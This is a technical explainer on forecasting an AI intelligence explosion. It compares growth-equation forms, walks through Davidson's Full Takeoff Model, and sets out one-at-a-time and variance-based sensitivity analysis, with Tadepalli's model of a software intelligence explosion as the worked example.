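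If no cycle can take less than 3 months, the first four doublings still take 45 months, and the fifth ends at month 48, when computing speed has grown 32-fold. Speed then doubles every 3 months, reaching a thousandfold gain at month 63 and a billionfold gain at month 123. Without the minimum, it would have reached both just before month 48. The two versions are identical for the first 45 months, so no one could distinguish them by measuring progress during that time.

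Growth becomes exponential here because each cycle yields exactly one doubling. If later cycles yielded larger gains, growth could keep accelerating even if cycles stayed at three months, as it does with f(A) = A². Ord therefore wants people to track cycle times separately from doubling times, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report them.

In Solomonoff's own equations, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the computer science community, and a fixed yearly budget adds artificial members to that community. The community reaches infinite size after 4.62 years at the highest level of spending he considered and after 21.51 years at a hundredth of that level. Any positive budget leads to infinity, so the form of the equations guarantees the singularity and the budget affects only its date. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his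 equations break down near that point, and instead predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over about 11 years.

### How short a cycle can get

Some ways of improving AI take much longer than others. In Ord's examples, replacing the technology that prints today's most advanced chips takes decades, improving initial training takes months, and redesigning a scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and check its work) takes seconds. The fastest methods change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same.

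Retraining is probably the most relevant delay for a software intelligence explosion. Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that progress still accelerates when each new generation needs a fresh training run. His theoretical analysis assumes that these runs get shorter as the explosion approaches, the kind of change that Ord's theorem requires. In his spreadsheet model, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the initial run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Davidson calls the paper a rough research note, and allowing for retraining barely changed the probabilities in his later simulation with Houlden, but a factor of two or three still matters to anyone forecasting a takeoff in months.

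Delays also make it harder to tell from progress so far whether a loop can sustain itself. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), another model with delayed feedback, the length of the delay determines how soon one can tell. The paper concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

### What A measures

A change of scale can turn one type of growth into another. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly over time. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of beating a given opponent, so the same progress looks exponential when measured in odds. Similarly, e^(e^t) grows faster than any exponential, but its logarithm is an ordinary exponential.

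Switching to a scale with a maximum can create or remove a singularity, but taking logarithms can't, because log A goes to infinity on the same date as A. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. Measured by failure rate, progress is linear and ends after ten months, when the rate reaches zero. The average number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. This second measure follows a power law with p = 2, although its singularity only means that the system has stopped making mistakes on those tasks.

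Ord warns that METR's time horizon is somewhat like the number of tasks per failure. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks METR uses, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

Software efficiency has a more natural unit than capability, since doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. Davidson counted a gain in capability as worth two doublings of running efficiency, which was partly a choice of scale. Efficiency could also be a misleading measure at the extreme, because even unlimited computing might not make AI systems good at work that nobody can score automatically.

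### Limits in practice

Ord doubts that anyone could shorten research cycles to nearly zero. If there is a minimum cycle time and each cycle improves A by a fixed percentage, growth can't stay faster than exponential. He thinks progress in an explosion could then start out exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI systems take over the research and shorten the cycles, become exponential again at machine speed, and finally level off. A power law might describe the acceleration well but fail long before A gets near its ceiling.

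The ceiling itself could come from several sources:

- Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and couldn't predict every chaotic system.
- The solar system has only one star to supply energy.
- Silicon chips and neural networks may have limits far below what physics allows.
- Training data may lack information that nobody has written down.
- The AI system that starts the explosion may have flaws that stop it early.

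These limits could be very far apart. A modeller who sets the ceiling at the physical limit assumes that no lower limit applies.

### The case for keeping a power law

A power law can be a good model even if its singularity never happens. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares growth models to theories of gravity, which also contain singularities. Physicists treat those singularities as the limits of a theory and keep using the theory elsewhere. He argues that a growth model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits the past and present than on what it does at infinity.

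Requiring a growth equation to behave sensibly for all time can also decide the result in advance. Sandberg describes economists who required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never start from zero at a finite date in the past. Among power laws, only p = 1 meets both requirements, so they concluded that knowledge grows exponentially. Sandberg objects that a simplified model doesn't need to hold for all time.

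The historical record doesn't clearly favour power laws, though. World population followed a curve heading for infinity until about 1970 and has since fallen below it. When the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world economic output over two million years, a few exponentials combined also fit better than a curve of that kind. His best fit used the constant-elasticity formula to combine three exponentials, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years.

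### Replacing the form and rerunning

Data on AI progress can rule out some forms of the growth equation but not others. *Think Fast* (2026) fitted curves to the time horizons of AI systems that answer without writing out their reasoning. An exponential explained 87% of the variation, a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, explained 82%, and a straight line explained 46%. When the researchers refitted the curves to resampled data, the hyperbola's date for reaching infinity varied widely, which was one reason they preferred the exponential.

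*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compares METR's exponential with an S-curve on METR's data. The exponential keeps climbing, while the S-curve levels off in the near future. The S-curve fits better, but it has more parameters, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't rigorous.

A measure can keep accelerating and still never reach infinity. One that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after and so on rises about 310-fold in a year, but it always stays finite. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out a singularity unless the modeller already assumes a particular form for the growth equation.

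A reader can test how much a given result depends on the form of the growth equation by replacing the equation with another that reproduces the growth seen so far, including any acceleration, and rerunning the simulation with the other inputs unchanged. The reader can then compare finite outputs, such as the time to a thousandfold gain, and ignore any date at which growth becomes infinite.

Suppose software efficiency has doubled three times, in 6, 5.3 and 4.8 months, and a modeller has fitted a power law with r = 1.2 and λ = 1. One alternative is Ȧ = k · A · (1 + c · log A), using natural logarithms. With A starting at 1 and c = 1/6, it has nearly the same initial acceleration as the power law. Another alternative is the same power law with a minimum doubling time of 3 months. The table shows how many months each form takes, with a plain exponential for comparison.

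| Form | First three doublings | Ten doublings | Thirty doublings | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 16.1 | 38 | 53 | 55 |
| Logarithmic form | 16.3 | 42 | 82 | never |
| Power law with a 3-month minimum | 16.1 | 39 | 99 | never |
| Exponential | 18 | 60 | 180 | never |

The exponential form doesn't reproduce the acceleration already seen, so it isn't a fair alternative to the other three. Those three differ by about a week over the first sixteen months, and nobody measures software efficiency that precisely. They reach a thousandfold gain in 38 to 42 months. Lowering r from 1.2 to 0.8 raises that time to 148 months, so the choice of r matters much more than the choice of form for a thousandfold gain. For a billionfold gain, the three forms range from 53 to 99 months, and the first three doublings give no basis for choosing between them.

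## Varying one input at a time

Even after a modeller has chosen the equations, the numbers in them are uncertain. The simplest way to find out which numbers matter is a one-at-a-time analysis, which changes one input while holding the others at their central values.

### The procedure

1. Run the simulation with every input at its central value and record one output, such as the length of the takeoff.
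2. Choose a low and a high value for each input from the evidence.
3. Run the simulation with the first input at its low value and again at its high value, then return it to the centre. Do the same for each of the others.
4. Draw the gap between each input's two results as a horizontal bar, with the longest bar at the top.

The picture is called a tornado chart, because the bars narrow towards the bottom. Seven inputs need only 15 runs.

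Davidson gives a toy version of the Full Takeoff Model with inputs that can be varied by hand. Takeoff lasts until the largest training run has crossed the gap between the effective compute needed for AI to perform 20% of cognitive tasks and the amount needed for 100%. The central value for this gap is 4 factors of ten. Better software, better chips and higher spending on chips together add 0.4 factors of ten a year. Companies also devote a growing share of the world's chips to the largest run, which adds about 0.3 a year until the share has risen tenfold. With these inputs, takeoff lasts 7.5 years if AI does not help with research.

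The low and high values below come from ranges that Davidson discusses.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, in factors of ten | 1 | 4 | 8 | 1.4 to 17.5 years |
| Software doubling time | 1 year | 2.2 years | 2.5 years | 5.3 to 7.8 years |
| Possible rise in the largest run's share of chips | 10-fold | 10-fold | 10,000-fold | 5.7 to 7.5 years |

The gap has by far the longest bar, about six times as long as the bar for software. The bar for the share of chips does not show that the result stays at 5.7 years whenever the share can rise more than about 50-fold. Above that point, the training run crosses the gap before companies reach the limit on their share. A few intermediate values are worth running to find thresholds like this.

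### Choosing the low and high values

In *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis*, part of its guidance for people who estimate the cost of government programmes, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) says analysts should document where each input's range comes from and always include assumptions made for lack of knowledge. According to GAO, varying inputs by a subjective percentage, such as raising and lowering them all by the same percentage, "does not constitute a valid sensitivity analysis".

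Changing every input by the same percentage treats a well-measured input and a wild guess as equally uncertain. The results also depend on the units. Adding 10% to the gap lengthens the toy takeoff by about five weeks if the gap is written as a factor of 10,000, but by a year if it is written as 4 factors of ten.

Finding a range from evidence is harder, as Davidson's estimate of the gap shows. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make the gap about 5 factors of ten. His estimate from brain size is smaller. People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher, so someone with a brain ten times as large would score 120 points higher if the trend held, though he says he is extrapolating "heroically". A model ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute, or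 2 factors of ten. He settles on 4, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objects to this way of combining the evidence. The reviewer argues that the brain comparisons give only a lower bound, because some tasks are much harder for AI than for people, and that a modeller should use the highest of several lower bounds, not their average. The reviewer found the evidence from language benchmarks most convincing, and it suggests a gap of at least 4. Raising the low value in the toy model from 1 to 4 shortens the top bar from 16 years to 10. How the evidence is read therefore matters more than the whole range for software progress.

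### Inside the Full Takeoff Model

The full model replaces the toy model's fixed growth rates with a feedback loop. At each time step, it multiplies software efficiency, compute per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run. This effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. In the central case, a training run of 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is enough for AI to do 20% of cognitive tasks, and 10^36 is enough for all of them. AI takes over those tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy where there is also enough compute to run the copies needed. The resulting gains in software, chips and income feed into the next training run.

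Investment speeds up at a point Davidson calls "wake up", when AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. The central values of r are 1.25 for software and 5 for hardware. With these values, the takeoff lasts about 5 years, or about 12 if AI gives no help.

Two kinds of substitution input limit that help. The first is the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks. If AI has automated a fraction x of the tasks, unlimited AI labour on them multiplies output by at most

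[1/(1−x)]^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which means σ = 0.67. The other two rows are added for illustration.

| σ | 20% of tasks automated | 50% automated | 90% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.67 | 2.0 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 32 | 100,000 |

Raising σ from its lowest value to its highest only doubles the limit at the start of a takeoff, but increases it a thousandfold at 90% automation.

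The second kind concerns machinery. Machines do a fixed share of tasks, and neither people nor AI can take those tasks over. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no new machinery would raise world output about 6-fold and speed up hardware research about 100-fold. In software research, the equivalent of machinery is the compute used to run experiments.

### What moves the duration and what moves the date

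Davidson moved each input from a "conservative" value, meaning one that gives a slower takeoff, to an "aggressive" one while holding the others fixed. He ranked the inputs by their importance for the length of the takeoff:

1. the compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks (the training requirement)
2. the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks
3. the penalty for doing research in parallel, which corresponds to λ
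4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how strongly the tasks left to people hold research back
7. how far longer thinking time can replace training compute

Ranking the inputs by their effect on the date of full automation would give a different order. Letting AI systems think for longer comes last in this list, but including it in the model brings the best-guess date forward by about 5 years. The reviewer had seen a version with this option turned off and considered that a serious flaw because the outputs were so sensitive to it.

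The date and the duration can even move in opposite directions.

| Change from the best guess | Full automation arrives | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Higher training requirement | later | longer |
| Wider gap, same training requirement | sooner | longer |
| Faster software progress | 2 to 5 years sooner | shorter |
| No help from AI before full automation | about 6 years later | 12 years instead of 5 |

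The second row is correct, though it looks like a mistake at first. If full automation stays at 10^36 FLOP and the gap widens from 4 to 6 factors of ten, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^30 FLOP instead of 10^32. It starts helping with research earlier, so the training run reaches 10^36 FLOP sooner, but the takeoff now spans 6 factors of ten instead of 4.

Davidson also gives dates for three training requirements. Full automation arrives in 2038 if the requirement is 10^33 FLOP, in 2044 if it is 10^36 and in 2050 if it is 10^39. Two inputs vary here, because the gap also widens from 3 to 4 to 6 factors of ten. A wider gap makes the date earlier, so raising the training requirement alone must delay it by more than 12 years.

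A Monte Carlo rerun with a lower distribution for the training requirement comes closer to isolating that requirement's effect. Lowering the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 moved the median date from 2043 to 2034 and shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. Part of the shortening probably comes from the gap, since the simulation draws smaller gaps when the requirement is low.

Epoch AI wrote the code for the model and published the results on a website. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the site's parameter importance page as a "superficial" sensitivity analysis and recommends the Monte Carlo results, based on 10,000 draws, as the better summary. Small differences on the site deserve little weight, because its *Monte Carlo analysis* gives a median takeoff of 2.9 years while the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 3.6.

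The definition of takeoff matters about as much as some of the inputs. In the same Monte Carlo runs, the median takeoff time is 4.3 years if takeoff is measured by tasks in AI research instead of tasks in the whole economy. It is 2.1 years if takeoff means the time AI takes to go from doubling human cognitive output to multiplying it by ten.

### The dates today

The model's dates reflect its 2023 inputs, some of which now look too low. Davidson deliberately made the cautious assumption that software efficiency had been doubling every 2.5 years, compared with 9 to 16 months in the GATE paper. He estimates that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by 2 to 5 years, moving the best guess from 2044 to between 2039 and 2042.

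Investment has also grown faster than in the model, where labour for software research grows by about 20% a year before the wake-up (median date late 2036) and 25% a year after it. AI companies have already been increasing their staff two- to threefold a year.

The newer data change the estimated returns to software research, r, much less. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at 1, slightly below the model's 1.25. So there is a good case for an earlier date than the model gave in 2023, but these figures don't strengthen the case for an explosion.

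### What it means to hold the rest fixed

The effect of widening the gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate 100% depends on which requirement the modeller holds fixed. If the modeller fixes the 100% requirement, a wider gap brings full automation forward. If the modeller fixes the 20% requirement, widening the gap from 4 to 6 orders of magnitude raises the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 10^38, which delays it.

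The same problem affects λ, because modellers usually estimate r from historical growth rates. Halving λ while leaving β alone lowers a central r of 1.25 to 0.63, and the model no longer predicts an explosion. But it also no longer fits the history used to estimate r. Restoring the fit requires halving β too, which returns r to 1.25. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's study, works through the case where both are halved for hardware research. If research spending grows steadily, the forecast stays the same. The lower λ only lengthens the delay before faster growth in spending leads to faster progress, which slows the takeoff somewhat.

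Some inputs can't sensibly be varied alone. For example, if the training requirement is 10^31 FLOP, the gap can't be 8 orders of magnitude, because 10^23 FLOP would then be enough to automate 20% of tasks, and companies had passed 10^23 FLOP by 2023 without automating that many. Investments in software, chips and training runs also tend to rise together, so varying them one at a time probably understates the effect of a general boom.

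### How much of the input space the method covers

A one-at-a-time analysis varies each input while holding the others at their central values, so it can't show interactions, where one input's effect depends on the values of the others. The reviewer raised this problem too, and asked Davidson to average each input's effect over the possible values of the other inputs and to report the interaction for every pair.

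*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to show how little of the input space the method can cover. If every input is rescaled so that its low value is −1, its central value 0 and its high value 1, the possible combinations of two inputs form a square. The one-at-a-time runs are at the centre and at the midpoints of the four sides, so they all lie within a circle that touches the sides. The circle fills π/4 of the square, or about 79%.

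Each further input adds a dimension, and the corners take up more and more of the space.

| Number of inputs | Share of the space inside the sphere |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 7 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

The 0.25% figure is the volume of a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, π^5/120, divided by the volume of the cube around it, 2^10. It overstates how much of the cube a one-at-a-time analysis covers, because the runs don't fill the sphere. Ten inputs with three values each have 59,049 combinations, and a one-at-a-time analysis tries 21 of them. The fastest takeoffs may well be in the corners of the cube, where several inputs are extreme at once.

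The method also can't test an assumption that the code doesn't treat as an input. The Full Takeoff Model multiplies hardware by software, so an algorithm that doubles efficiency does so at every scale, and no slider lets the gain vary with scale. The reviewer cited a comparison in which transformers, the network design behind current language models, gained a larger advantage over an older design as compute increased. Extrapolating that trend from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP makes the newer design about 150 times more valuable than the model would assume. Three such advances would multiply effective compute by several million.

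### When one input at a time is enough

The ranking can be right even if most combinations of inputs are never run. If a model is additive, meaning that changing one input shifts the result by the same amount whatever the other inputs are, those 21 runs are enough to predict all 59,049 combinations exactly.

A quick check for interaction is to set the two inputs with the longest bars to their high values together. If the combined change is close to the sum of the two separate changes, the inputs interact little, at least at those values. Measuring changes as ratios can help when a model multiplies or divides its inputs. For example, if the time to cross a gap is distance divided by speed, doubling the distance adds more years at a low speed than at a high one, but it always doubles the time. The effects of distance and speed are therefore additive on a logarithmic scale.

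One-at-a-time runs are also useful for a first screening, especially when a simulation has dozens of inputs and each run is slow. For example, *Takeoff speeds report* finds that a physical limit on chips hardly affects the results as long as it is at least 10^25 FLOP per dollar. A modeller could fix that input and use the remaining runs to test others. But an input that has little effect near the central values may matter a great deal elsewhere, so it's safer to repeat the screening from a second starting point, such as one with a much lower training requirement.

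These runs also help expose errors. If an output doesn't change when an input moves across its whole range, the code may never use that input. If the output moves in an unexpected direction, as the date does when the gap widens, the modeller should be able to explain why before trusting the result. Because only one input has changed, the modeller can start by tracing how the code uses it.

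## Varying all inputs together

A global sensitivity analysis draws every input at random from its range, runs the simulation many times, and divides the variation in the results among the inputs. A Monte Carlo simulation does the first two steps. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) calls those steps uncertainty analysis, because they show how uncertain a prediction is but not which inputs are responsible.

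### Two indices

Modellers usually measure variation by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If Y is the output and X_j is one of the inputs, the first-order index of X_j is

S_j = Var(E[Y | X_j]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | X_j] is the average output over all runs that share one value of X_j. If that average changes a lot as X_j moves through its range, S_j is high. S_j is the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of X_j.

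The total-effect index also counts interactions:

T_j = E[Var(Y | X_~j)] / Var(Y)

X_~j stands for every input except X_j, so T_j is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone knew all the other inputs.

With three independent inputs, the variance splits into seven parts:

1 = S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₂₃ + S₁₂₃

S₁₂ is the interaction between the first two inputs, and S₁₂₃ is the interaction among all three. The total-effect index of the first input, T₁, is the sum of all parts involving it, S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃. Ten inputs would give 1,023 parts, so *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2022) recommends reporting just S_j and T_j for each input. If the two are equal, the input acts additively. A gap between them means that the input interacts with others, but doesn't show which ones.

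Suppose an explosion requires two independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding. A quarter of runs then produce an explosion, so the variance of the yes-or-no outcome is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Learning whether the first condition holds moves the chance of an explosion to either 50% or zero, and the variance of those two chances is 0.0625. The first-order index of each condition is therefore one third. The remaining third is interaction, so each total-effect index is two thirds. A one-at-a-time analysis that started from a point where both conditions fail would show no effect from either, because changing only one never produces an explosion.

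The first-order index is the better guide to which input to measure next. Simplifying a model by fixing some of its inputs requires the total-effect index, because an input with a first-order index of zero can still affect the output through interactions with other inputs.

### Estimating them

Modellers estimate both indices with a method called pick-freeze, which reuses the same samples and needs far fewer runs than the most obvious method. To estimate S_j, that method fixes X_j at, say, 1,000 values and runs the simulation 1,000 times at each, which takes a million runs per input.

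1. Draw two independent tables of random inputs, A and B. Each has N rows, and each row is a complete set of inputs for one run.
2. For each input, make a copy of A and replace that input's column with the column from B.
3. Run the simulation on every row of A, B and the copies.
4. To get T_j, compare each row of the copy for X_j with the same row of A. The two differ only in X_j. Half the average squared difference between their results, divided by the variance of the output, is T_j.
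5. To get S_j, compare each row of that copy with the same row of B. These two share only X_j. The covariance of their results, divided by the variance of the output, is S_j.

This takes N runs for A, N for B and N for each copy. With ten inputs and N = 1,000, that makes 12,000 runs, compared with 21 for a one-at-a-time analysis. The 12,000 runs take a little over three hours at one second each, or more than eight days at one minute each. Skipping B saves N runs, and the remaining runs are enough to calculate all the total-effect indices.

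The random error shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many runs. At N = 1,000 the error on a small index is roughly 0.03, so an index of 0.02 can't be distinguished from zero. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative formula that works better for indices below about 0.1 but needs four sets of inputs instead of two.

Random combinations of inputs also make a simulation more likely to crash or malfunction. Saltelli and colleagues suggest this as one reason modellers prefer to change one input at a time. They also count it as an advantage of the global method, since modellers rarely run a global analysis without finding an error in their code.

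### A model with two requirements

Tadepalli used this method to study whether a software intelligence explosion occurs. In his task model, a company has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips for running AI researchers. Humans can do every research task, but AI systems can do only some. When technology improves by 1%, AI output per unit of compute rises by η% (eta) and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ% (mu). Tasks are hard to substitute for each other (the elasticity of substitution, σ, is between 0 and 1).

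An explosion requires both of these quantities to be above 1:

- efficiency returns = λη/β
- capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

The efficiency returns are r, the returns to software research, applied to the compute needed to run AI systems. If the efficiency returns are above 1 but the capability returns are not, the human-only tasks eventually limit research output. Output can't exceed what unlimited AI labour would produce, which is the same limit as in the Full Takeoff Model. At σ = 0.61, halving the share of human-only tasks raises this limit about sixfold. The capability returns measure how quickly the limit rises.

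When only the capability returns are above 1, AI systems take over more and more tasks, but the company has to spread an AI workforce of about the same size across them. Research output can't exceed the combined labour of the company's people and AI systems, which grows too slowly.

Nobody can observe η or μ directly, so Tadepalli rewrites both conditions using growth rates:

- efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R
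- capability returns = (k · s · g_h) / ((1−σ) · g_R)

| Symbol | Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν | Efficiency progress | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | log-normal |
| g_R | Growth in research input | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | log-uniform |
| g_h | Growth in time horizons | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | log-normal |
| s | Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | uniform |
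| k | Tail index of task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | log-uniform |
| σ | Substitution elasticity between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | uniform |

The growth rates are logarithmic and yearly, so 0.92 means 2.5-fold a year and 1.93 means a doubling every 131 days.

The tail index k determines how much more research AI automates as its time horizon grows. It measures how quickly the amount of work falls off as tasks get longer. Tadepalli assumes that an AI system with an eight-hour time horizon, for example, can do every research task that takes a person up to eight hours and none that takes longer. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work at k = 1.31, but only 30% at k = 0.52.

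The estimate of k is based on little data. Its baseline value of 1.31 comes from the 15 tasks in METR's suite that took human testers more than four hours. Including every task over one hour increases the sample to 27 tasks and lowers k to 0.52, which sets the bottom of the range.

### What 200,000 draws show

Tadepalli drew the six inputs independently 200,000 times.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
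|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

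The capability returns are 3.45 at the baseline values, but their median across the draws is 2.01, mainly because two baselines are well above the middle of their distributions. The baseline for σ is 0.61, while the uniform distribution it is drawn from, 0 to 0.83, has a mean of 0.42. For k, the baseline is 1.31 and the median draw is 0.99. A one-at-a-time analysis from the baselines would therefore have an unusually favourable starting point.

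These are the first-order indices for whether an explosion occurs:

| Input | First-order index |
|---|---|
| Efficiency progress | 0.45 |
| Growth in research input | 0.11 |
| Tail index | 0.02 |
| Substitution elasticity | 0.02 |
| Software share | 0.01 |
| Growth in time horizons | 0.00 |
| All inputs except efficiency progress, learned together | 0.24 |

Efficiency progress dominates. None of the draws in its slowest fifth explode, compared with 85% of those in its fastest fifth.

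The last row also gives the total-effect index of efficiency progress. *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023) defines an input's total-effect index as 1 minus the index of all the other inputs together. For efficiency progress, this is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, of which 0.45 comes from efficiency progress by itself and 0.31 from its interactions with the other inputs.

The effect of growth in research input, which ranges from 0.64 to 1.15, depends on efficiency progress. If efficiency progress is below 0.64, efficiency returns are below 1 whatever the growth in research input, and if it is above 1.15, they are always above 1. Growth in research input can therefore affect whether returns exceed 1 only in the roughly half of draws where efficiency progress falls between those values.

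The indices support Tadepalli's call for better data on efficiency progress, but a perfect measurement would still leave 55% of the variance.

### What one-at-a-time runs miss

At the baselines, both returns are above 1, so the model predicts an explosion. Suppose a modeller moves one input at a time to its least favourable value and keeps the others at baseline. Either slow efficiency progress or fast growth in research input is enough to prevent the explosion, but none of the other four inputs changes the prediction. The capability returns are 1.35 if only σ drops to 0 and 1.37 if only k drops to 0.52. No other single change takes them below 2.3. The modeller would conclude that the capability requirement always holds.

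If σ and k both drop, however, the capability returns fall from 3.45 to 0.54 and there is no explosion. Either drop alone cuts the returns by about 60%, which is not enough to prevent an explosion.

σ and k don't have to be extreme for the capability returns to fall below 1. With σ = 0.2, k = 0.7 and everything else at baseline, the returns are 0.90. More generally, they are below 1 whenever k is less than 0.97 × (1−σ). About 15% of the possible draws of σ and k meet this condition, but varying one input at a time never produces any of them.

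The effects of σ and k on the capability returns add on a logarithmic scale. They interact only because the output is a yes or no with a threshold at 1. Comparing combined and separate changes in the returns would therefore miss this interaction, so a modeller who cares about a threshold has to check the combined runs against that threshold.

### Why the substitution elasticity scores low

An index of 0.02 for σ looks odd, given that σ determines the result in some other models.

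This is partly because σ affects only the capability requirement, which 85% of draws meet. A moderate change in σ makes no difference when the capability returns are 3 or 4, and no value of σ can produce an explosion when the efficiency returns are below 1.

The range sampled for σ also matters. Tadepalli assumes that research tasks are complements and samples σ only up to 0.83, so his draws never cross σ = 1, where the model's behaviour changes most. At or above that value, the capability requirement holds automatically.

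He also leaves out experiment compute, so σ here applies only between research tasks. The resulting limit on research output rises as AI systems take over more tasks, whereas it would be fixed in a model where experiments are the bottleneck. So the low index is not evidence that a shortage of experiment compute is unimportant. The model also omits AI systems with better research judgement than the best people, which are another possible route to an explosion, so the indices don't cover them either.

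Even within the model, 0.02 understates the role of σ. A rough calculation from the same formulas and ranges suggests that about a third of draws explode at σ = 0, compared with 56% at σ = 0.83, and that the total-effect index of σ is about 0.15. A modeller who fixed σ at its baseline because of the 0.02 would remove most of the cases in which capability is the bottleneck.

### Testing the ranges

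An index measures how much an input's present uncertainty contributes to the result, so it changes when the input's range does. For example, the logarithm of the efficiency returns is ln g_ν − ln g_R, which has no interactions. With Tadepalli's ranges, efficiency progress accounts for 85% of the logarithm's variance and research input for 15%. If better data halved the spread of efficiency progress on a logarithmic scale, the formula would stay the same but efficiency progress's share would fall to 58%.

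His range for efficiency progress combines four published rates: 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The lowest covers only improvements that work equally well at any scale of training. The centre of the distribution is a weighted average of the four rates, with half the weight on the first, and the spread is a weighted average of their individual uncertainties. The spread therefore reflects how precisely each study measured its own rate, but not how far the studies disagree. The resulting 95% range, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes 0.09 even though that estimate helped set the centre. If a modeller instead picked one of the four sources at random for each draw, using the same weights, a sixth of the draws would be centred on 0.09. None of those could explode, so the index for efficiency progress would probably be higher than 0.45.

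The simplest test is to change the ranges of the most important inputs and run everything again. Reusing the existing runs takes less computation. To try a new distribution, the modeller weights each run by how likely its inputs are under the new distribution divided by how likely they were under the old one, then recalculates the indices.

Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, calculate, without additional model runs, which small change in the input distributions would alter a given index the most. If even that change doesn't affect the ranking of the inputs, the ranking is fairly secure.

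Reweighting works only where the original draws are reasonably dense. As the new distribution moves away from the old one, a few runs receive most of the weight and the estimates get noisier. Hart and Gremaud suggest accepting changes that increase the standard deviation of an estimate by up to 50%. The method couldn't test an efficiency rate of 0.09 here, because 200,000 draws from Tadepalli's distribution almost certainly include none that low. A modeller who expects to use reweighting should therefore start with wide ranges.

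### Testing the choice of output

The same inputs can have quite different indices for different outputs. For the logarithm of the capability returns, the six ranges imply these shares of the variance:

| Input | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Substitution elasticity | 0.49 |
| Tail index | 0.30 |
| Software share | 0.12 |
| Growth in research input | 0.06 |
| Growth in time horizons | 0.02 |
| Efficiency progress | 0 |

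So σ moves from near the bottom of the ranking to the top, and efficiency progress drops out of the ranking. The first assumption to study is σ if the question is how quickly automation will relieve the human bottleneck, and efficiency progress if the question is whether an explosion happens at all.

Yes-or-no outputs produce large interactions, particularly when one of the answers is rare. In the earlier example with two conditions, if each has a 20% chance of holding instead of 50%, each first-order index drops from one third to one sixth, and interactions account for two thirds of the variance. Low first-order indices for a rare outcome, such as a takeoff lasting a few weeks, don't mean the inputs are unimportant.

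Dates and durations cause another problem. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) points out that these indices describe variation around the mean, which makes them less suitable when the median or the extremes matter. If the output is the date at which software becomes infinite, a few runs with r just above 1 would account for most of the variance because their dates are so late, while runs with r at or below 1 have no date at all. A modeller can instead use the logarithm of the time to a thousandfold gain, or whether that gain happens within two years. The indices for all of these outputs can be calculated from the same set of runs, so there is little reason to report only one output.

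### When inputs are correlated

Dividing the variance into separate parts assumes that the inputs are independent. Suppose an output is the sum of two equally uncertain inputs with a correlation of 0.5. Learning one input also reveals something about the other, so each has a first-order index of 0.75, and the two add up to 1.5. Each input's total-effect index is only 0.25, because knowing the other input already removes some of the uncertainty about it. When inputs are independent, an input's total-effect index is never lower than its first-order index.

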